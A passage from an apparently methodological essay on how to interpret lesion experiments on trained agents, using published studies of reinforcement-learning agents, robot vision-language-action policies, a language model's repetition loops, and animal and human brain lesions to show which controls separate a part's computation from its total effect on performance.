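Lesioning a unit that makes an agent search new places can leave the agent without food, keys or any other reward it has to find. The agent may get none of these even if it could still use them all.

*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a result that could have this cause. Researchers took trained agents whose artificial neurons communicate by brief pulses and stopped the neurons' internal state from persisting from one moment to the next. The success rate fell by 0.447 on average, and the rate of "no-resource failure" rose by 0.430. These figures are good evidence that the agents relied on persistence, but they do not show whether the agents searched badly or failed to recognise resources they came across.

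Giving the agent the result of a successful search can separate these possibilities. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), undamaged agents with recurrent memory most often took about 250 steps to converge on a solution from a cold start. When they started with the memory state that an agent has after converging, the most common time fell to about 50 steps. It stayed there even when the parts of that state that the analysis had not marked as important were randomised. The same method would suit a lesion study. If a lesioned agent fails from a cold start and succeeds with the memory supplied, it can still use a solution but has trouble finding or storing one.

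Exploration helps an agent only by changing what it encounters, so a defender of the total effect could correctly object that a test with fixed observations removes that benefit. But replaying the early part of an episode would still show the unit's influence on the agent's choices, because the lesioned network would stop choosing unvisited places.

### A unit that avoids trouble

The hardest case is a unit that keeps the agent away from situations it handles badly. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a path, where it succeeds 90% of the time, or by a narrow bridge, where it succeeds 40% of the time. The intact agent takes the path in 95% of episodes, and a lesion lowers this to 50%. The success rate falls from

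$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.875 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65 .$$

The unit affects only the agent's choice of route. Most of the lesioned agent's failures now happen on the bridge because it goes that way more often, and the intact agent is just as bad at crossing bridges. The location of the failures therefore doesn't show that the unit handles bridges.

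Now suppose that the intact agent could cross the bridge 90% of the time. The same lesion would no longer affect the success rate, although the unit would still steer the agent toward the path. Cummins's examples suggest that whether the unit has lost its function depends on what we want to explain. The unit no longer contributes to how reliably the agent reaches its goal, much like the vacuole in salt water. But it still helps explain why the agent takes the path. Cummins says that pigeons' wings would still have the function of enabling flight even if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive.

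People with brain damage can show a similar loss of caution. Korn, Vunder and colleagues (2017), in *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test*, compared 17 healthy women with a pair of identical twins who had damage on both sides of the brain to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. In a computer game, the participants collected tokens worth money and lost all the tokens from a round if a predator caught them. As a round went on and they had more to lose, the healthy women spent more time near a safe corner. The twins did this less, stayed closer to the predator and collected more tokens as time passed. Anyone who looked only at tokens collected might think the damage had improved their play.

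The finding comes from only two patients, so it needs other evidence to support it. In the same study, a sedative that reduces anxiety had a similar effect on healthy people. However, Korn and colleagues note that amygdala lesions have made rodents more cautious in tests with obvious rewards. They also could not distinguish the twins' loss of caution from that of patients with hippocampal damage. The two regions may have different functions, but comparing the effects of lesions in this game would not show that.

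### Choosing the question

The dispute is easier to settle if we allow "function" more than one meaning. The philosopher Millikan (2021) thinks it is pointless to argue over the one correct analysis and more useful to ask which notions help with which problems. The total effect is the right measure for predicting how a damaged agent will behave, or whether it is safe to use, because the agent will meet the consequences of its own actions. A researcher who wants to locate a computation in the network should instead hold inputs and memory equal between the intact and damaged agents.

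Lesion tests on a recorded answer and tests in which the model writes its own answer can point to different parts of a network. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that get stuck while writing long lists. One model, asked for the 88 constellations, got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. The researchers silenced parts of one layer at a time on a recorded answer and measured the change in the probability of the next repeated word. The strongest effects were in layers 13 to 15. When they let the model write complete answers, the edit they selected as most effective changed one neuron in layer 10 and another in layer 12.

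Lazaridis and colleagues explain that the recording shows where the model settles on the repeated word, while complete answers show which edits keep it from entering the loop. Their explanation is plausible, but the layers they selected may not be reliable. In six further recordings from each model, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they originally selected. When this model was set to reason before answering, they also could not distinguish the effect of the chosen edit from that of random edits of the same size.

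### Reading combinations of results

Combining the tests tells a researcher more than any one of them, although each pattern still has more than one explanation.

| Result | Conclusion it supports | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop, but normal performance from later states of the intact agent | The agent needs the part to reach those states, but not to continue from them | The restored memory contains something that the lesioned agent could not have stored |
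| Large change in replay, but no drop in closed loop | The part affects ordinary decisions, and feedback masks the damage | The old and new actions are equally good |
| No change in replay of intact recordings, but failure after a disturbance | The agent needs the part to recover | The lesion weakens every response slightly, and only the disturbance is demanding enough to reveal it |
| A drop from every starting state | The agent needs the part throughout the task | The replacement value disrupts later layers, whatever the part normally does |
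| A higher score | The part makes the agent cautious, and the test rarely punishes recklessness | The lesion weakens a response that was too strong |
| No change in any test | The tested tasks do not depend on the part | A backup has taken over |

Each alternative can be tested further. To test whether restored memory explains normal performance from later states, the researcher can have the lesioned network recompute its memory from the recorded observations. The researcher can also test whether the old and new actions are equally good by taking each one from the same restored state and letting the intact network continue.

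An experiment on rats illustrates failure after a disturbance, although it compared ordinary behaviour and did not use replay. Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (*A robust role for motor cortex*, 2023) trained 11 rats with motor cortex lesions and 11 without to cross a row of raised steps. By the fourth training session, the lesioned rats took 4.4 seconds on average and the others took 4.6. But when steps collapsed unexpectedly, the lesioned rats were clearly impaired. Lopes and colleagues conclude that the motor cortex helps rats respond quickly to surprises.

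A general weakness might also go unnoticed on easy, stable steps. Crossing time is a coarse measure, and some rats with larger lesions crossed as quickly as the others while their hind paws slipped much more often. But the 11 rats with lesions limited to the motor cortex did not have this problem, which makes a general weakness less likely for them. The rats also had four weeks to recover from surgery, so their brains may have adapted in ways that a frozen network cannot.

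A drop in performance from every starting state needs particularly careful interpretation. If the drop shrinks when the researcher replaces the component's value with its average instead of zero, the zero probably caused some of the harm. If the drop stays the same, the component may still have a narrow job. For example, an agent that cannot press the button at the end of a task will fail from every earlier state, however well it does everything else. Scoring the earlier stages separately would reveal this.

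## What published lesion studies of agents establish

Researchers have lesioned agents that balance poles, play video games and control robot arms. Most let the damaged agent run and measured its performance. A clear drop in performance is good evidence that the agent used the lesioned part, but researchers usually also make claims about what the part does. How well the evidence supports those claims depends on the controls, which differ a good deal between studies.

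### Early experiments, 2018 to 2022

An early experiment avoided the closed-loop confound by never letting the damaged agent act. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, studied a network that guides a metal loop along a curving wire without letting the two touch. The network takes a picture as input and outputs how far to move forward, move sideways and rotate. They trained it from scratch five times, divided its second-to-last layer into ten groups of neurons, and zeroed one group at a time. They compared the intact and damaged networks' outputs on the same 24 pictures.

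Removing a group shifted the output in one direction regardless of the picture, and only a few groups had a large effect. When the researchers sorted all 50 lesions by their effects, they found six clusters, each with lesions from at least four of the five networks. They concluded that the networks, like brains, localise their functions.

Because the pictures were the same and the network has no memory, these are fixed-state effects. But the shift hardly depends on the picture, which suggests that the group mostly supplied a constant push rather than information about the wire. Replacing the group's activity with its average instead of zero would remove the constant part of the shift and leave only the part that comes from information about the wire. It is also hard to say how much a constant push would matter in practice, since the robot might see the loop drifting off-centre and steer back.

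In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) ran agents with parts of their networks silenced. They trained the agents on three tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole attached to a moving cart, swinging up a pendulum that has no cart, and balancing a pole on a cart. Each agent's network had a first layer of 400 units and a second of 300. The researchers silenced a block of neighbouring units in one layer for a whole episode, then repeated the test with the block moved along by ten units. The blocks ranged from 5% to 90% of a layer.

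The balancing agent generally tolerated losing up to half of its first layer, while both swing-up agents got steadily worse as they lost more of it. In the second layer, even small lesions greatly reduced the performance of the two agents that had a cart, but the pendulum agent's performance fell little until it had lost more than a third of the layer. Meyes and colleagues suggested that the first layer represents how to swing a pole up and the second how to control a cart.

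The drops are real, but this explanation of them is weak because it compares different networks, each trained on its own task, and the tasks differ in the range of situations they involve. An agent trained only to balance the pole sees it nearly upright for most of the episode, so it may need less of its first layer, whatever that layer does. A swing-up agent that never raises the pole gets no chance to balance it, so its return doesn't measure whether it still can. Starting the lesioned agent with the pole already upright would test this.

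Meyes and colleagues also recorded how each unit's activity correlated with the agent's actions. In the cart swing-up task, they found that silencing units 100–119 or 270–289 of the first layer made the agent fail and distorted the correlations of the surviving units. They treated the distortion as a cause of the failure, but it could equally be a result. A pole spinning at high speed gives the surviving units different inputs, so their activity would change even if they were working normally. The correlations also depend on the agent's actions, which the lesion changes directly. Replaying the same inputs through the intact and lesioned networks would show how much of the distortion remains.

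In a more informative recording, a damaged agent swung the pole up, held it briefly and dropped it. Its activity already differed slightly from the intact agent's at the start of the swing. If both episodes began from the same position, this early difference is probably due more to the lesion than to the situations the agent met later.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a different problem, the redundancy and competition between parts of a network. Their agent played the video game Space Invaders with a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections, and averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. They lesioned each neuron and connection individually, running 512 trials of 16 games for each, and then lesioned many combinations of them.

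The most damaging single lesion was to neuron 0's connection to itself. But silencing neuron 0 completely, which removes that connection and ten others, did no harm. This is because neuron 0 is the output for "no action". One input excites it and its self-connection inhibits it, so without the self-connection the agent stands still too often. Cutting the exciting input as well restores normal play.

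To account for such interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of removal. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most important, and the connection that excites it had a negative value because it does harm when the self-connection is missing. But the closed-loop confound remains, because every score in these averages came from a damaged agent playing its own games, so the Shapley values divide up total effects. Fakhar and Hilgetag caution that the values do not show what an element computes. Their explanation of neuron 0 is convincing because they also traced its connections and knew which action it produced.

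The study also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activity. Lesions that changed the correlations more tended to lower the score more, which seemed to support the ranking from single lesions. Feedback through the game could produce this agreement. Twelve of the 19 neurons receive only a compressed version of the screen, so the correlations among them can change only if the game unfolds differently. If a lesion makes the agent stand still, both the score and the screen change, so the two measures are not independent evidence.

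### Confidence and plans

An agent's wiring can sometimes rule out the closed-loop confound. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* describes agents in a small grid world that see a faint cue, then walk to one of two zones to report which cue it was. On half the trials they also report their confidence. The confidence output reads only from the self-model, a module that summarises the agent's internal state. The part of the network that chooses where to walk does not read from this module.

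The experiment tested 20 trained agents with the self-model intact and with its output replaced by zeros. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.5% to 88.2%. The probability that an agent was more confident on a correct trial than on an incorrect one fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance level.

The self-model has no influence on walking, so the lesion cannot change the agent's movements. Given the same random numbers, the intact and lesioned agents would follow the same path and meet the same cues, so the small difference in accuracy is presumably due to chance. The wiring also guaranteed that the lesion would make the confidence reports useless. With its only input fixed at zero, the confidence output stayed close to 0.54 on every trial, so it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The 0.92 is more informative because it shows that the self-model had learned to carry information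 about likely mistakes.

The same paper also reports a lesion to the workspace, a shared memory that the agent uses to choose its actions. Switching it off reduced the confidence measure to 0.492, compared with 0.856 for intact agents scored the same way. The closed-loop confound applies again here because the workspace affects where the agent walks. Replaying an intact agent's observations to the lesioned agent would show whether the lesioned agent's confidence reports still fail when it sees the same cue.

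Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, steered an agent's network by adding signals to it, which raises the same questions as lesioning it by removing them. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The researchers used simple classifiers to find patterns in the agent's memory that predicted the direction from which it would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square.

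They then built levels that had a short and a long solution. The agent normally chose the short one. To change its plan, they added the pattern for "never" at squares along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. Each percentage below is an average over five sets of patterns, each tested on 200 levels:

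| Layer | Agent's route, learned patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, learned patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

General damage would rarely make an agent solve a puzzle by one particular longer route, so the result supports the view that these patterns influence its plans. For the agent's own route, the random control is weaker evidence than the averages suggest. Its standard deviations were 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random patterns must have worked far more often than others. The evidence is much clearer for the box's route in layer 3, where random patterns worked 4.1% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

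The researchers suppressed the short route at every step, so the agent's later moves could reflect the continuing intervention, its new position on the board, or both. Stopping the intervention after the first altered move would show whether the new plan lasts.

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave its network 15 extra rounds of computation. The plans they read from its memory predicted its later behaviour better as the rounds went on. The board had not changed, so the improvement came from processing inside the network. Neither experiment shows that the agent needs these patterns, because the researchers would have to erase them to find out.

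### Robot policies that follow instructions

Vision-language-action policies control robots using camera images and a written instruction. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, lesioned the connections inside two of them, π0.5 and OpenVLA. They blocked attention, the mechanism that lets one part of the input or output draw on another. Some lesions stopped the policy from consulting the images or the text while it generated movements. Others stopped images and text from influencing each other beforehand. The table gives success rates on four sets of simulated tasks, with 200 episodes per set:

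| Policy | Blocked connection | Long tasks | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5 | Images to movements | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | Text to movements | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5 | Between images and text | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| π0.5 | Between images and text, and text to movements | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
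| OpenVLA | None | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA | Images to movements | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
| OpenVLA | Text to movements | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies mainly on a direct route from images to movements, while OpenVLA relies on both images and text. As a control, they blocked inputs that they expected to be unimportant at that stage. Blocking the instruction's words reduced π0.5's performance by only 1.3 percentage points, and blocking a line break reduced OpenVLA's by 0.4, so blocking attention is not harmful in itself. But the line break is a single input and an image supplies many, so this control is smaller than the image lesion.

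Blocking the exchange between images and text reduced π0.5's success on the long tasks to zero, but success rose to 71.5% when a second lesion also stopped the movements from drawing on the text. As in the Space Invaders network, the second lesion undid much of the harm from the first. One possible explanation is spoofing. Text processed without the images may produce signals that were absent from training, and the policy works better without them. In that case, the 0% mostly measures the harm from distorted text, not the policy's need to combine text with images. On the goal tasks, the second lesion did not help, so the exchange may be necessary there.

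These success rates also come from closed-loop runs. They show that π0.5 cannot do the tasks if its movements cannot depend on the images, but not whether it needs the images to find the object, grasp it or carry it. Blocking the connection from a chosen stage onward would help show which of these stages require the images.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested five vision-language-action policies and one policy that takes no instructions, in more than 420,000 episodes. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a larger network's activity as a combination of a few patterns, or features. Removing a single feature had no effect in 28–92% of the concept-task combinations they tried. They consider this consistent with redundancy, in which several features carry the same concept. Alternatively, the task might not need the feature, or feedback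 could mask the loss. Comparing the policy's outputs with and without the feature on identical frames would reveal a masked loss.

Some policies were much more fragile than others. In most layers of the movement-generating networks of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, at least 40% of the feature removals cut success by 50 percentage points or more. For the other three policies, the share was below 10% in almost every layer. Such a large drop shows that the policy cannot tolerate the removal, but many different faults could cause it.

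The autoencoder used to lesion features can also do damage itself. In π0.5, researchers replaced the network's activity with an autoencoder's approximation that averaged over the 50 movements the policy plans at a time. Success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the approximation captured more than 95% of the variance. Researchers should therefore compare a feature lesion with the policy running on the complete approximation, not with the untouched policy. Otherwise they may blame the missing feature for harm that the approximation caused.

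Grant and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of the robot policy π0.5 during one task and used it to overwrite the policy's activity during another. In simulation, the arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a real arm, the recorded activity made the robot do the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs for one pair of tasks and 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. The robot did that task in none of 49 runs without the recording and in one of 48 with a random pattern of the same size. When the researchers moved the object 10–15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 runs.

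The researchers conclude that such policies learn movements tied to fixed positions, which would explain why the policies often fail when someone moves an object. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the late layers contain nearly everything that determines the movement. At every step, the researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer network with activity recorded when the object was in its old position. If they numbered the layers from zero, these are the last two, which leaves the network little opportunity to respond to the new scene. Overwriting them is close to replaying the old movements, so even a policy that had located the object during the recording would send the arm to the old position. Without the recorded activity, the same policy went to the moved object, so it can use the object's current position, at least for shifts of this size.

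### Random lesions of equal size

*Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports lesions of attention heads in a world-action model, a robot policy that generates both movements and a video of what will happen next. From 720 heads, the researchers selected 24 that seemed to locate the next place to grasp or release an object and 48 that seemed to follow motion. Silencing the 24 "next-interaction" heads lowered the success rate from 57.89% to 40.61%, and silencing the 48 "motion" heads lowered it to 0.94%. Both lesions lowered success substantially more than silencing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

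This control rules out the possibility that losing any 24 or 48 heads would do as much harm, but it can't show what the heads compute. Suppose the corridor agent has 100 units, ten of which handle turning at the junction, and a researcher mistakenly believes that these ten open doors. Silencing them lowers the number of doors opened in 1,000 episodes from 855 to 180. A random set of ten contains one turning unit on average, so silencing it might leave the number at around 800. The ten units therefore pass the control even though the researcher is wrong about what they do.

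The control does not reveal the mistake because it compares two total effects. A large difference shows that the chosen units matter more to the outcome than most units do, which could be true of units for turning, opening doors or keeping the camera steady.

The number of random sets matters too. If the chosen set is no different from $k$ random ones, it still has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of doing the most harm, which is one in six with five random sets and one in twenty with nineteen. Running each random set for thousands of episodes doesn't lower this chance, because it only measures the same few sets more precisely.

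Lesions of the same number of units may also differ in how much they disrupt the agent. The chosen heads could be more active than average, or sit in layers where any damage is harmful. A stricter control would use replay to find random lesions that alter as many decisions as the chosen one does. If the chosen lesion still lowers success more, the changes it makes to decisions must do more harm, either immediately or through the situations they lead to.

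The best evidence for what Zhu and colleagues' next-interaction heads do comes from how they selected them. On fixed frames, they hid the part of the image that contained the next target from one head at a time and measured how much the head's output changed. They then hid four other parts of the image:

- a randomly chosen part
- a part as far from the gripper as the target
- the previous target
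- the target after the next one

They ranked the heads by how much more the next target mattered than the most important alternative. Because this comparison uses equal inputs, it shows that the selected heads respond specifically to the next target. The lesion shows that the policy needs these heads to perform well. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the policy uses the heads to find its target.

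The case for the motion heads is less complete, despite the larger drop. Zhu and colleagues selected them because their attention matched the movement of objects between frames, which shows only a correlation. Silencing them disrupted the motion in the predicted videos. But the model generates its video and its movements together, so a badly distorted video might ruin its movements whatever the heads normally contribute. The two drops are also hard to compare, because one lesion removed twice as many heads as the other.

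### Sorting failures by stage or cause

Researchers can learn more from a drop in success by recording how each episode failed. Zhu and colleagues report that robots without the next-interaction heads often missed the object they were reaching for. In one policy that Grant and colleagues studied, overwriting activity in the movement network made the arm reach for the wrong places, while overwriting activity in the vision and language network made it stall until time ran out. The success rate fell to zero in both cases, but the different failures suggest that the two networks have different functions.

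In the corridor, sorting the failures by location reveals the researcher's mistake. After lesion A, 80% of episodes fail at the junction and 2% at the door. After lesion B, 5% fail at the junction and 76% at the door. Stage counts like those Jia recorded for the compressed robot controller serve the same purpose.

But failures compete with one another, because an episode that has already ended cannot fail again. Imagine a game level with a pit followed by an enemy. The intact agent falls into the pit in 2% of episodes, and the enemy kills it in 5% of the episodes in which they meet. A lesion raises the rate of falls to 60% and does not affect how the agent fights. Deaths from the enemy then drop from

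$$0.98 \times 0.05 = 4.9\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.40 \times 0.05 = 2\%$$

of all episodes. A researcher who counted deaths per episode could conclude that the lesion made the agent better at fighting. Counting deaths per encounter gives 5% for both agents.

Counting per encounter can also mislead if the lesion changes which enemies the agent meets, as it did with the easy and hard doors. An agent may also fail somewhere other than where the lesion altered its decision, as in the example of the path and the bridge.

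A researcher also has to decide what counts as a cause. If a robot arm approaches a cup at a poor angle and then drops it, one person might record a bad approach and another a bad grasp. It helps to write the categories down before looking at the results, and to have someone sort the episodes without knowing which agent produced them. Restoring the state just before the grasp and letting the intact policy continue from there can settle many of the remaining cases.

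### Paired starts and shared observations

Starting both agents in the same situation ensures that neither gets an easier set of tasks. Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 from the same starting layouts with its normal instruction and with an empty one. With the empty instruction, success fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene makes the goal fairly clear, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where it does not. The same pairing would work for a lesion, although removing the instruction is not itself a lesion. They used only one starting layout for each task, so the figures may not hold for other layouts.

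Paired starts keep the situations equal only until the first altered action. They make the estimate of the total effect more precise but don't separate the effect into its parts. Sokoban has no chance events, so if the agent also chooses its actions deterministically, any change of route on a single level must come from the intervention.

Comparing the intact and lesioned networks on the same observations, as Lillian and colleagues did with their 24 pictures, keeps the situations equal at every step. For many recent robot policies, the two networks should also start from the same random numbers. π0.5, for example, produces a movement by refining random numbers, so even the intact policy gives slightly different movements for the same picture. Using the same random numbers can also reduce the number of comparisons needed, as it can in restored-state rollouts.

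The corridor shows how the safeguards differ. Suppose the researcher thinks that both lesion A and lesion B silence a part that opens doors:

| Safeguard | Result for lesion A, which damages turning | Result for lesion B, which damages opening | Reveals the mistake about lesion A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lesions of equal size | Far more harm than random lesions | Far more harm than random lesions | No |
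| Paired starts | 180 doors opened instead of 855 | 190 doors opened instead of 855 | No |
| Sorting failures by stage | 80% of episodes fail at the junction | 76% of episodes fail at the door | Yes |
| Same observations | Only the choice at the junction changes | Only the choice at the door changes | Yes |

Sorting failures works well here because the task has two clear stages and every door is equally hard to open. Comparing choices on the same observations requires neither condition, but it does require recordings that include both the junction and the door. It also doesn't measure how much each altered choice reduces success, so a researcher who wants to explain the drop still has to run the agent.
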